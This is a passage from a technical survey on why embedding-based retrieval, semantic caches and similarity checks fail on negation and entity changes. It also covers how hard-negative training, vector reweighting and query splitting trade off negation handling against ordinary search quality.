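| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% |

The models did no better with both pages than with neither, even when the correct page came first. Swapping the order of the pages changed 11.4% to 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model. These models were much less reliable than the doctor reading a page of search results.

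We can use these figures to estimate accuracy when the retriever can't tell the two pages apart and orders them at random. Accuracy would average about 77% if both pages fit in the prompt and about 67% if only the top page fits. Both are lower than the accuracy with no search.

The estimate is pessimistic for ordinary use, because every question in the test has a misleading page and the models could not reply that the sources disagree. The correct and misleading pages also differ by much more than a "not". Newer models may handle conflicting sources better. Qwen3.5-9B lost only 2 points when the misleading page came first, while the older Phi-4 lost 19. But with the misleading page alone, Qwen3.5-9B got 36.5% right. Even a better model can compare the two pages only if the retriever supplies both.

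### When a cutoff decides alone

A semantic cache stores earlier questions with their answers. When a new question's cosine similarity to a stored one exceeds a cutoff, the cache returns the old answer without running the language model. This saves time and money, but nothing checks whether the answer fits the new question.

Choosing a better similarity cutoff often can't solve this failure, because questions that need a different answer can score as high as questions that need the same one (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, *Similarity Is Not Validity*, 2026).

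PayPal engineers encountered this failure in a tool that answers questions about business data. In *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources*, Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report that "revenue growth" and "revenue decline" queries often exceed 0.95 similarity under OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, as do queries about the same quarter of different years. They tested a cache on 54 rewordings of stored questions and 146 questions that needed a different answer, including 62 with a changed entity and 30 with a reversed meaning. All 146 passed the similarity cutoff, while seven of the rewordings fell below it.

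The PayPal cache therefore also checks that the entities, the type of request and the polarity match, and that the answer is still current. With these checks, it returned no wrong answers and still recognised 47 of the 54 rewordings. Rathore and colleagues chose the questions to fool a similarity-only cache, so neither result is an error rate for normal traffic.

A cache can fail completely when prompts differ only in their entities. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested shopping instructions that differed only in the item's name and price. GPTCache, a popular open-source cache, returned only wrong matches.

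Error rates are also high in tests with more varied questions, though negation is only one of the causes. InfoQ describes a cache for banking questions tested with 1,000 queries and seven embedding models. At a cutoff of 0.7, between 19% and 99% of queries got a wrong answer, depending on the model. A customer who said "I don't want this card anymore" received instructions for closing an investment account, with a match score of 0.887. Choosing a separate cutoff for each model reduced the errors to between 13% and 27%. Filling the cache in advance with good questions and near misses, and keeping vague or misspelled queries out of it, reduced them to between 4% and 9%.

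Some wrong answers from a cache are not caused by errors in similarity matching. In *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Shah (2026) found that 15% of queries got a wrong cached answer even in a test where users repeated earlier questions word for word, presumably because the stored answers were already wrong. Checking each answer against freshly retrieved documents eliminated these errors but reduced the share of queries served from the cache from 41% to 4%.

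Strict error limits generally reduce the share of queries a cache can answer. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) tested caches with error limits of 0.5% to 2%. On chat queries, vCache, an existing method, could answer only about 3% to 14% from the cache.

### A check that passed every edit

Some systems use a cutoff as a safety check. A drift guard compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if the meaning seems to have changed. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias audited a production guard that raised an alarm when the cosine fell below 0.60.

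Frias tested the system on 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning, and it flagged none of them. One edit turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug, and the original and edited versions scored 0.96. The lowest of the 56 scores was 0.83, far above the alarm level.

The guard also passed all 15 faithful rewrites in the test, but raising the cutoff would have helped little, because those rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, in the same range as the harmful edits. Even the best cutoff, chosen using the correct labels, gave a balanced accuracy below 0.58. Balanced accuracy averages the share of harmful edits caught and the share of faithful rewrites passed, so guessing gives 0.50.

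Negation was not the worst problem. The table shows the AUROC for four kinds of edit. Here, AUROC is the chance that a faithful rewrite scores higher than a harmful edit. A language model wrote the second set in a separate session, without access to the first set or the code.

| Edit | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation weakened ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
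| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

In the first set, every weakened obligation scored higher than every faithful rewrite. Changing "must" to "should" replaces one word with a related one, and changing a dose may replace only a number, so these edits probably change the vector very little. The scores for negation are better, but still close to guessing. Each figure comes from few edits, so the exact order of the four is uncertain.

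### Three repairs that did not last

The production guard's encoder did no better than guessing in Frias's balanced test, so an obvious fix is to use a better encoder. Frias also tried a formula that combines cosine similarity with word overlap, and a cross-encoder trained on natural language inference. In the table, a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Repair | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
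| Better encoder (mxbai) | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Cosine combined with word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Inference cross-encoder | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The better encoder failed on both sets because real rewrites, unlike those in the balanced test, vary in word overlap. Two of the repairs looked promising on the first set but scored close to chance on the second.

Differences in word overlap may explain why the combined formula failed on the second set. Faithful rewrites shared between 11% and 50% of their words with the original in the first set, and between 6% and 79% in the second. Treating high overlap as a warning sign works when faithful rewrites change most of the words, but it wrongly flags those that change only a few. Frias had predicted that this repair would succeed, and a team that tested it only on the first set might well have put it into use.

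The second set has only 30 harmful edits and 10 faithful rewrites, so these results can't rule out a modest benefit. The cross-encoder's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71. Frias also audited only one deployed guard, so the result of 0 out of 56 may not be typical.

However, widely used software has the same kind of cutoff. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models, has an answer grader that accepts an answer if its similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.8. On Frias's test pairs, the grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder. LangChain, a similar toolkit, has a filter that removes a document as redundant if its similarity to another document is above 0.95. The filter dropped the conflicting document in 20% to 90% of cases. Neither toolkit's tests for these components included a pair of texts with similar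 wording and opposite meanings.

A duplicate filter can also remove the advantage of having a reader. If it runs between the search and the language model, it can delete a denial that the retriever correctly found, leaving the model with only one side.

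## Does contrastive training with hard negatives fix the problem, and what does it cost?

Frias tried replacing the encoder and adding a second score. A more direct approach is to train the encoder on texts that resemble the right answer but deny it or name someone else. Brief training of this kind can raise a model's score on negation tests several-fold. But in most experiments that also measured ordinary search, the dense retriever got worse at it, sometimes so much that it became useless.

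### Why a hard negative teaches more

The InfoNCE loss, as its gradient showed, pushes each negative away in proportion to its share of the softmax. At a low temperature, that share falls off very quickly. Suppose the temperature is 0.05 and the relevant passage scores 0.80. A lone negative that scores 0.78 has a share of

$$\frac{e^{0.78/0.05}}{e^{0.80/0.05}+e^{0.78/0.05}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.4}} \approx 0.40$$

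If the negative scored 0.20 instead, its share would be $1/(1+e^{12})$, or about six millionths. The loss therefore pushes the hard negative away about 65,000 times as hard as it would push a negative scoring 0.20.

The direction of the push matters too. If we treat the similarity as the dot product of the query vector $q$ with a document vector, and write $w$ for the negative's share, the gradient for the query is

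$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q} = \frac{w}{\tau}\,(d^- - d^+)$$

Training moves the query vector along $d^+ - d^-$, the positive document's vector minus the negative's. When the two documents differ only by a "not", what they have in common cancels out, leaving only the effect of the "not" on the vector. A NevIR item depends on the same difference. When the negative is about something unrelated, such as a soup recipe, the difference mostly reflects the subject, which the model could already recognise.

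In a batch of 32,768 pairs, the size used for E5, each query has 32,767 random negatives. If they all scored 0.20, they would together account for 11% of the softmax probability, while a single hard negative scoring 0.78 would account for 36%.

*LLM2IR* (2026), which turns language models into retrievers, describes an extreme case. Its matching pairs were pieces cut at random from the same text, so the model could match them by their overlap. Without hard negatives, the loss fell to zero after the first batch and the model stopped learning. Using passages that BM25 had found for their shared keywords as hard negatives made the task difficult enough to be useful.

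### Where hard negatives come from

Natural language inference data was an early source of hard negatives. For a given sentence, annotators had written one sentence that follows from it and another that contradicts it. SimCSE, a training method that Gao, Yao and Chen published in 2021, used the first as the positive and the second as the hard negative. A contradiction can be any incompatible statement, such as "a man is sleeping" for "a man is playing the guitar", so many of them do little to train a model to handle "not".

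Mining is now the standard way to get hard negatives. An existing retriever searches the collection for each training query, and the high-ranking passages that nobody has labelled relevant become the negatives. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Hard Negatives Hurt* that mining can find only what the collection contains. Few collections include both a passage and a copy of it with the claim reversed or one name changed.

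In *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval*, Khattab, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a query, its right answer and a mined negative, and had it write a harder negative. They describe the results as irrelevant or contradictory passages that stay close to the query in wording and topic. But their published prompt has no mention of contradiction. In it, they ask for a realistic document that uses similar terminology but doesn't answer the query, and that is harder than the mined negative but not "a super hard negative". Most of the generated passages are therefore probably related text rather than reversals of the right answer's claims.

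Zhang and colleagues specify the error more precisely by having a language model first list the requirements a passage must meet to answer the query, such as naming a particular enzyme or describing events in 2019. The model then writes passages that each break one requirement and meet the rest. It can substitute a related entity, shift to a neighbouring question (the enzyme's structure instead of its function), or violate a condition such as the date. It imitates the style of real passages from the collection.

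### When the negative is really a right answer

Mining hard negatives is risky because most datasets label only one or two correct passages per query. The highest-scoring unlabelled passages are the most likely to be hard negatives, but also the most likely to be correct answers that nobody labelled. If one of these false negatives scores 0.85 and the labelled passage scores 0.80, a softmax at a temperature of 0.05 gives the false negative 73% of the probability the two share. The loss then most strongly penalises a passage that the model was correct to rank first. *ARHN* (2026), which proposes a way to relabel such passages, notes that repeated errors of this kind can make training unstable.

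False negatives are common in some datasets. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini look for right answers among the hard negatives of popular training sets, and GPT-4o recheck what it found. They write that up to 56% of MS MARCO training examples contain at least one false negative, although the counts in their table (326,301 of 485,823) come to 67%. An MS MARCO example has 25 hard negatives on average, and it is counted if even one of them is a right answer.

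Relabeling the false negatives as positives raised the average nDCG@10 on BEIR from 0.508 to 0.515 for E5-base and from 0.504 to 0.518 for a retriever built on Qwen2.5-7B. Deleting them helped E5 less and didn't help the Qwen model. The gains are modest given how many labels were wrong.

A precaution that takes less work is to reject any mined passage that scores too close to the right one. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* and *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025), a report on training small late-interaction models, both keep only negatives whose similarity to the query is below 95% of the right passage's. If the right passage scores 0.80, the cutoff is 0.76, so the filter discards a passage that negates the answer but scores 0.78. This is the usual protection against false negatives, but it tends to remove any examples in the collection that could teach a model about negation.

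Writing the negatives avoids the filter and gives some control over whether they are wrong. Khattab and colleagues had two other language models check a sample of GPT-5's passages, and these models classified 95% to 96% of the sample as on topic but not correct answers.

Passages with inverted claims need more care, because whether they are wrong answers depends on the query. For the query "Does this drug prevent strokes?", a passage saying that it does and an inverted copy saying that it doesn't are both relevant. Labeling the copy as a negative therefore creates a false negative, and training on it penalizes the retriever for matching by topic. For the query "Which drug failed to prevent strokes?", only the passage reporting the failure is relevant.

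### Training on NevIR

Weller and colleagues set aside 948 pairs from NevIR and trained three models on them for 20 epochs (complete passes through the data). The dense retriever, multi-qa-mpnet, had scored 11.1% before this training. It made most of its gains in under three epochs, while ColBERT improved slowly over nearly all 20. The vectors of the paired documents were almost identical at first and moved apart during training.

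When van den Elsen and colleagues repeated the experiment, the dense retriever and ColBERT ranked about 50% of the pairs correctly, and the cross-encoder about 75%. The dense retriever rose from far below the score of random ranking to twice that score.

The same training left the model barely able to do ordinary search. On 500 MS MARCO queries, the version chosen for its NevIR score alone had an MRR@10 of 0.06. A system would get the same score if it ranked the right passage first for 6% of queries and left it out of the top ten for the rest.

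One of the failed searches was for a particular person. After training, the model no longer matched the name and ranked documents about other well-known people higher. This is a single example, but it suggests that training on negation can make a model worse at telling entities apart.

Stopping training earlier gave a much better tradeoff. The balanced version, which had the highest average of NevIR score and MRR@10, scored only about one point lower on NevIR and reached an MRR@10 of 0.20, which is still poor for a search engine.

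Gains from training on either NevIR or ExcluIR carried over to the other dataset only for the cross-encoder, MonoT5-base, and not for the dense retriever, ColBERT, or a listwise reranker built on Mistral-7B. Van den Elsen and colleagues credit MonoT5's size and its reading the query and document together. But Mistral also reads them together and is about 30 times as large, so something else must explain the difference. Training on both datasets at once gave every model its best or nearly its best result on each, so one dense retriever can learn both tasks if it sees examples of both.

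### More kinds of negation

If a model learns only the kinds of negation it sees, a more varied training set should help. Petcu and colleagues generated data to cover their ten types of negation. They trained multi-qa-mpnet on 2,114 of these examples, on a similar number from NevIR, and on a mixture of the two. The table lists the NevIR score first and MRR@10 on MS MARCO second.

| Training data | After 1 epoch | After 6 epochs | After 20 epochs |
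|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 12% / 0.35 | 51% / 0.17 | 52% / 0.06 |
| Generated | 34% / 0.33 | 38% / 0.07 | 40% / 0.03 |
| Mixed | 36% / 0.26 | 52% / 0.03 | 50% / 0.01 |

By the end of training, the generated data helps with negation but does further harm to ordinary search, as Petcu and colleagues conclude. They also stress how quickly it works, and the most useful result in the table comes after only one epoch on this data. The model's NevIR score had tripled from its level before any training, and its MRR@10 was only 0.02 below that of the model trained for one epoch on NevIR, which had learned almost nothing.

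Most of the damage came later, when the NevIR score was rising slowly. The model made 20 passes over about 2,000 examples, so it was probably memorising its training data. Some of that data is also doubtful, since people agreed with the intended answers to both queries in only about two-thirds of the instances they checked.

The stopping rule of van den Elsen and colleagues averages the two scores, so it would hardly distinguish a model with 34% and 0.33 (average 0.335) from the one they chose, with 48.9% and 0.20 (average 0.345). Anyone running a search engine would probably prefer the model with 0.33. However, this result comes from one training run, and we picked it out after seeing the scores.

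ColBERT's MRR@10 fell less than the dense model's as it improved on NevIR. After 20 epochs of training on NevIR, its score had risen from 21% to 45%, while its MRR@10 had fallen from 0.37 to 0.34. The Mistral reranker reached 78%, and its MRR@10 rose from 0.53 to 0.60. Rerankers reorder a list that another method retrieved, so their MRR@10 isn't comparable with a retriever's, but neither model's MRR@10 collapsed as the dense model's did.

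*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* uses far more data. GPT-3.5 wrote four negated and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences. For a sentence about a flying plane, the negations include "is not flying", "there is no plane", "the non-flying plane" and "the plane is grounded". The negated versions served as hard negatives and the hedged ones, such as "is reportedly flying", as positives. Pairing each negated version with each hedged version of the same sentence gives 248,000 training examples.

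They trained all-mpnet-base-v2 on these and called the result HedgeMPNet. The table compares it with the original and with NegMPNet, which other researchers had trained from the same model on 80,000 pairs from negation datasets. MTEB is a broad benchmark of embedding tasks, including retrieval.

| Test | Original | NegMPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR (chance 25%) | 8.1% | 18.1% | 40.6% |
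| ExcluIR (chance 50%) | 69.3% | 46.8% | 73.1% |
| MTEB, all 56 datasets | 58.8 | 56.8 | 57.1 |
| MTEB, retrieval only | 43.1 | 36.1 | 35.8 |

HedgeMPNet reached 40.6% on NevIR without training on it and improved slightly on ExcluIR. This supports the idea that varied training data helps a model transfer what it has learned. Kong and colleagues similarly found that diverse data generally helped on harder retrieval tasks. NegMPNet lost as much retrieval performance as HedgeMPNet but gained far less, and it fell below chance on ExcluIR.

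On general benchmarks, HedgeMPNet's retrieval score fell by 17%. Its overall average fell by less than two points, partly because classification improved, and the paper describes its performance as competitive. For someone who wants the model for search, the retrieval score is more relevant than the average.

One example suggests that HedgeMPNet does more than react to negative words. The original model gave "Global warming is real" a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". HedgeMPNet lowered the first score to 0.39, although "hoax" is not a negative word, and raised the second to 0.85, as it should if it treats "no doubt" as a double negation. This example covers only three sentences on one topic, so it can't show how general the behavior is.

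Negation scores rose with as few as 10,000 training examples, and the best balance between negation and general ability came at around 150,000, well short of the full set. Training only on the hedged sentences slightly improved the model's score on a small general benchmark but did not improve its negation score.

### A small model that beats a large one

The best-known success with entities used only the other passages in the batch as negatives, with no hard negatives. In *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries*, Xu and colleagues trained a Chinese BGE model with 0.1 billion parameters on queries that a language model had written for each passage. Some queries were summaries or long questions, and others were keywords and short phrases for everything a user might look for. The keywords for an electricity bill, for example, included "utility bill", "payment status" and "2021 electricity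 fee".

The table gives nDCG@10 after training on 40,000 image captions. Xu and colleagues had removed any training captions that closely resembled the test captions. EcomRetrieval and VideoRetrieval test searches for products and videos by title.

| Training queries | CapRetrieval | EcomRetrieval | VideoRetrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BGE) | 0.789 | 0.646 | 0.699 |
| Summaries | 0.846 | 0.625 | 0.675 |
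| Keywords | 0.886 | 0.583 | 0.616 |
| Both | 0.918 | 0.602 | 0.652 |

The best model without this training, GTE with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.866. The small model clearly beat it when trained on captions, and still scored slightly higher (0.872) when trained on keywords for web articles instead. During this training, a caption's vector has to be close to a dozen different short queries, which forces it to represent each detail. The weakness on simple queries was therefore not due to the model's size or the use of a single vector, at least for texts of about 30 tokens.

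But the two other searches got about 7% worse, and training on keywords did more harm than training on summaries. A query for the second season of the television series *Alone* in Chinese should above all return *Alone*, but the model trained on keywords gave too much weight to "Season 2" and "Chinese". Xu and colleagues call this the granularity dilemma. A generated keyword list gives every detail equal weight, while real queries show which details people care about.

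Some of the measured loss may not be real, because the labels in these two datasets come from users' clicks and miss many good results. Still, the pattern resembles the one for negation, even though this training included no hard negatives. Further training for one purpose seems to make the vectors worse for others that the original training had balanced.

### Does sensitivity have to cost retrieval?

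Ralev and colleagues tested this, expecting a loss because of the theorem they adapted from Kang and colleagues. They trained two versions of each of four dense retrievers, one on 100,000 examples from Natural Questions and the other on the same examples plus 23,857 sentences, each paired with a near-copy that had a different meaning. These pairs made up 19.2% of the second version's training data. A third of the edits altered a negation, a third exchanged roles or moved a modifier to another noun, and a third reversed a spatial relation. The table shows mean nDCG@10 on NanoBEIR, a set of scaled-down BEIR datasets, one of which also comes from Natural Questions.

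| Model | Ordinary training | With structural negatives | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

The share of queries with a correct first result fell even more, by 12% to 13% for the three small models and 44% for the larger one. Runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same scores, so chance doesn't explain the losses.

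In return, similarity between the edited sentences and their originals fell substantially for negations and spatial reversals. Average similarity also fell for swapped roles and modifiers, but the scores stayed too spread out for a cutoff to separate them from the rest. The comparison didn't include paraphrases. If their similarity to the originals fell just as far, the models had become more sensitive to wording rather than meaning.

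The training recipe makes that quite possible. A contrastive example needs an anchor, a positive and a negative, and Ralev and colleagues used each original sentence as its own positive. A vector's cosine with itself is always 1, so the loss has nothing to pull closer, except for small differences if the network adds random noise during training. It can only push away the edited copy and the other sentences in the batch. None of these examples teach the model that "Norway will agree to Denmark's proposal" should stay close to "Norway will accept Denmark's offer", and the model can easily reduce the loss by treating every change of wording as important. That would hurt a search engine, because the right passage almost never repeats the query.

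The temperature may have made matters worse. To bring a lone negative's share of the softmax down to 1%, the model has to put it below the positive by

$$\tau \ln 99 \approx 4.6\,\tau$$

At the temperature of 0.1 that Ralev and colleagues used, the gap is 0.46. If the positive's cosine is fixed at 1, the loss keeps noticeably lowering the cosine between a sentence and a copy with one added "not" until it reaches about 0.54. Two sentences about the same event shouldn't be that far apart if the retriever also has to match topics. A temperature of 0.02 would require a gap of only 0.09.

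A fair test of the theorem would repeat the experiment with real paraphrases as positives and a lower temperature. It would also need a control whose extra examples have the same format but ordinary negatives, to show whether the edits or the format caused the loss. The 40% drop is the result least certain to generalise, because it comes from one model and the learning rate varied with model size.

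The recipe is probably not the whole explanation, though. HedgeMPNet was trained with hedged sentences as positives to pull closer, and its retrieval score still fell by 17%. But its training examples were all pairs of short, similar sentences, with no queries or passages to preserve its search ability. Ralev and colleagues mixed in ordinary search data but used a poor positive, so neither experiment combined good positives with search data.

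### Training without the loss

Zhang and colleagues come closest to that combination. They use real queries and passages, mined negatives, and generated negatives that each break a single requirement. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on about 10,000 queries from each of four datasets. The table shows nDCG@10.

| Negatives | mMARCO (Chinese) | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
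| 15 mined | 0.688 | 0.559 | 0.772 | 0.568 |
| Simply generated, none mined | 0.000 | 0.068 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 15 mined, 3 simply generated | 0.693 | 0.554 | 0.743 | 0.532 |
| 15 mined, 3 targeted, adjusted loss | 0.718 | 0.572 | 0.782 | 0.590 |

Adding three negatives generated by a simple method to the 15 mined ones lowered the score on three of the four datasets. Training on generated negatives alone gave very poor results, probably because all of the negatives and none of the positives were machine-written, so the model could reduce its loss by recognising a language model's style. Recognising that style doesn't help it rank a collection that contains no machine-written text.

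The mixed training shows signs of the same shortcut. Early on, a generated negative had slightly more weight in the loss than a mined one. By the last checkpoint, its weight was less than 1/200 of a mined negative's, because the model had learned an easy way to reject it. About 24% of the simply generated passages also formed their own clusters in the embedding space, compared with 3% of the targeted ones, which were generated with real passages as a guide to style.

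The adjusted loss is meant to block the shortcut:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\left[-H + \left(m - \tfrac{3}{18}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the generated passages' combined share of the softmax over all 18 negatives, $H$ is the entropy of how that share divides among the three, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. $H$ is highest when the three shares are equal, which means the passages are equally similar to the query, although Zhang and colleagues say that maximising $H$ spreads them over a range of similarities. The benefit more likely comes from the squared term, which keeps the generated negatives about as hard as the mined ones.

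Both parts of the method improved the score on TriviaQA. The full method scored 0.590, compared with 0.568 for mined negatives alone. Removing the extra loss terms lowered the score to 0.576, and removing the targeted passages lowered it to 0.571.

Khattab and colleagues also found that generated negatives could help. They trained four language models as retrievers on medical and general data, with either mined negatives or negatives generated by GPT-5, and averaged nDCG@10 over 12 search tasks. GPT-5's negatives raised the score by 4.2% for Qwen3-0.6B, 2.0% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 2.4% for a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4, but lowered it by 0.8% for Mistral-7B. They suggest that larger models already learn enough from mined negatives, but this is only a guess, because they tested one model of each size, each from a separate family, with one run of each.

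*Negative Matters* (2025) instead varies the difficulty of the negatives. A language model writes them at several levels of similarity to the right answer, and training proceeds from easy to hard. This produced better results on MTEB than earlier ways of generating negatives. The gradual approach fits the warning in *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* that a model trained only on near-misses may fail to learn broader distinctions.

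These results show that training on hard negatives with a wrong entity or date doesn't have to damage ordinary search and can improve it. They don't show how much better the models became at rejecting a wrong entity or a denial, because Zhang and colleagues and Khattab and colleagues measured only ordinary search. The generated negatives were also easier to tell from right answers than a sentence with an added "not" would be. Khattab and colleagues found that GPT-5's passages had an average cosine of 0.56 with the query, close to the 0.54 of mined negatives and well below the 0.73 of right answers.

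*Omni-NegCLIP* (2026), a study of images and captions, retrains the early layers of CLIP's text encoder on captions with negation. The new model did better than the original CLIP on two kinds of negation and also on COCO, a standard test of matching photographs to captions. Some of the improvement on COCO may come from the further training on captions, since CLIP's original web data was less like COCO's captions. A text retriever already trained thoroughly for search has less room to improve in that way and more existing performance to lose.

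## Which remedies other than hard-negative training work?

Retraining changes an encoder for every query, which is one reason improving negation so often makes ordinary search worse. Other remedies leave the encoder unchanged and instead adjust its output vectors, rewrite the query, add a word-matching search or check the results. The best-supported remedy for denials is to rerank a shortlist with a model that processes the query and document together, and for names that the retriever misses, it is word matching. Splitting the query works fairly well for exclusions such as "A but not B".

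### Reweighting the finished vector

Embeddings may contain information about negation that has too little effect on cosine similarity. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tries to increase that effect by weighting some dimensions of the embedding more heavily than others.

Cao first measured how similar the models score a sentence and its negation, using sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Among pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1, the models scored the first sentence as closer to its negation than to its partner about 52% of the time. A rating of 0.6 means "roughly equivalent" with some important information different or missing. So the models score a negation about as close to the original as a sentence that people judge to differ in an important detail. That is reasonable for matching topics but too close for checking a claim.

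The method then uses triplets made up of a text $T$, a paraphrase $P$ and a negated version $N$. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so Cao can calculate how much each dimension helps the paraphrase beat the negation:

$$v_k = \frac{T_k P_k}{\|T\|\,\|P\|} - \frac{T_k N_k}{\|T\|\,\|N\|}$$

Averaging $v_k$ over all the triplets and dividing by the largest average gives each dimension a score $\bar v_k$, which determines its weight:

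$$w_k = \frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_j e^{a\bar v_j}}$$

The constant $a$ sets how strongly the weights favor high-scoring dimensions. At $a = 0$ all the weights are equal, which gives the ordinary cosine. At $a = 2$, three dimensions that score 1, 0 and −1 get 87%, 12% and 2% of the weight.

Reweighting the embeddings improved results on tests of both simple and complex negation. On the complex test, however, weights fitted on simple negations brought only a small gain, and weights fitted on 200 samples from the complex test itself helped more. The useful dimensions therefore seem to depend partly on the kind of negation.

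Word overlap may also explain some of the improvement. A negated sentence made by adding "not" keeps nearly all the original words, so dimensions that represent wording or subject tend to score it above the paraphrase and get low weights. Lowering those weights would improve the ranking even if the other dimensions represented negation no better than before, but it would also make the vectors worse for finding documents on a subject. Cao uses the weighted vectors only for tasks involving negation. The calculation takes almost no compute, but a search engine would need a way to determine when to apply it. The tests also compared sentences rather than searching a collection.

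### Subtracting what the user doesn't want

If the query vector for "a car but no traffic light" points partly towards traffic lights, an obvious repair is to remove that part. For a query vector $q$ and a unit vector $c$ for the unwanted concept, projection gives

$$q' = q - (q \cdot c)\,c$$

The new vector is perpendicular to $c$, so a traffic light no longer raises a picture's score. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, call this effect dilution and argue that a search for cars without traffic lights needs rejection, meaning that a traffic light lowers the score.

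For example, suppose "car" and "traffic light" have perpendicular unit vectors. One picture's vector is 0.5 car, and the other's is 0.5 car + 0.5 traffic light.

| Query vector | Picture without the light | Picture with the light |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 car + 0.6 light (negation ignored) | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 car (light projected out) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 car − 0.6 light (light rejected) | 0.40 | 0.10 |

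Projection produces a tie. Only a negative coefficient for the light ranks the right picture first.

*Know-Thy-Not* presents a proof that contrastive training can't produce that negative coefficient. The pictures that match "a car but no traffic light" contain no traffic lights, so the part of the loss that pulls matching pairs together doesn't depend on the traffic-light coefficient. Since the query vector has a fixed length, a coefficient of zero minimizes that part of the loss.

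The proof leaves out the half of the loss that pushes the query away from negatives. Training moves the query along the positive's vector minus the negative's. If the negative shows a traffic light, that difference has a negative traffic-light component, which is the push that is missing according to the proof. The conclusion of an appendix on hard negatives is that the model would learn only a general reaction to "without". But that argument depends on the encoder adding up a separate vector for each token, and real encoders aren't restricted to this because they use attention.

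A single query vector can also reject a concept without any training. Subtracting twice the projection instead of once would turn the first row of the table into the third. So the argument gives a good reason why projection alone falls short, but it doesn't show that a single query vector can only dilute a concept, not reject it.

The method itself adds a second score by comparing the picture's similarity to "traffic light" with its similarity to "car" and subtracting a penalty when the first is relatively high. Kim and colleagues tested it on collections in which every picture contains the wanted object and some also contain the unwanted one. With the largest SigLIP 2 model, mean average precision, which measures how well the right pictures rank above the others, was 61.5% for the original query, 78.6% after projection and 87.1% with the penalty. The gains appeared across nine models with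 the same settings. The main comparison doesn't include a query vector that subtracts more than the projection does, so we can't tell how much of the last gain requires a second score.

Alshehri and colleagues go further and handle the logic entirely outside the encoder. Their simplest version estimates the probability $p$ that a picture contains an object and scores "no X" as $1 - p$. With this score, a picture without the object outscored one with it 88.7% of the time. The rate was 11.2% for CLIP's own "no X" query and at most 19.0% for six versions of CLIP retrained on negation or hard negatives. This result follows from the formula, because CLIP was already good at detecting objects and $1 - p$ reverses the ranking for "X".

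Both studies tested only image or video search. A picture can show that a junction has no traffic light only by leaving it out, but a document can mention traffic lights to say that there are none. Subtracting "traffic light" would lower that document's rank, even though it is what the user wants.

### Splitting the query

For text, the more common approach is to split the query into what the user wants and what they don't. The need for this is clearest when two queries mention the same things. *LogiCoL* (2025) compares, for example, a request for films set in both Libya and Tunisia with one for films set in Libya but not Tunisia. The two should share no results, yet ordinary dense retrievers gave them very similar embeddings. *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (2026) attributes the difficulty to compressing the whole query into one vector, which makes it hard to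 enforce several independent conditions.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BoolQuestions*, tested a literal version of the remedy. For example, a language model splits a question about what causes upper abdominal pain but is unrelated to liver issues into two simple questions joined by "not", and the retriever searches for each. The program then removes from the first list every passage that is also on the second, subtracts scores and ranks the remaining passages.

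With an older dense retriever on MS MARCO passages, this method cut the share of unwanted passages in the top ten from 54.6% to 3.9%. But MRR@10 also fell, from 0.130 to 0.109, so the right passage tended to rank lower or drop out of the top ten. Because the program deletes whole lists, it can discard good passages. For example, a passage about stomach pain may also come up in a search about the liver, especially if it compares the two, and the program then discards it even if it answers the question well. Results also get worse when the language model splits the question poorly.

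E-SENS, the method of Kim and colleagues, lowers the scores of unwanted documents instead of deleting them. GPT-4o mini writes a short query for the excluded part, which they call the trap, and the final score is

$$S(d) = s(d,q) - \beta\, s(d,q_{\text{trap}})$$

where $\beta$ is the size of the penalty. The table gives results for Qwen3-Embedding-4B on the ExcluIR queries, both with the original query as $q$ and with the version that leaves out the exclusion.

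| Main query | Penalty $\beta$ | Right document in top 5 | Excluded document in top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 94.2% | 73.6% |
| Original | 0.3 | 93.8% | 43.5% |
| Original | 0.5 | 92.7% | 21.7% |
| Original | 1.0 | 81.8% | 3.2% |
| Exclusion removed | 0 | 93.5% | 32.1% |
| Exclusion removed | 0.2 | 93.1% | 17.2% |

Just deleting "without bringing up Dayton International Airport" from a query has a larger effect than a penalty of 0.3. Kim and colleagues prefer to keep the original query because the rewritten one can lose context that helps find the right document. But among settings that find about the same share of right documents, the rewritten query with a small penalty does better for both Qwen3 models, and the two approaches are close for OpenAI's.

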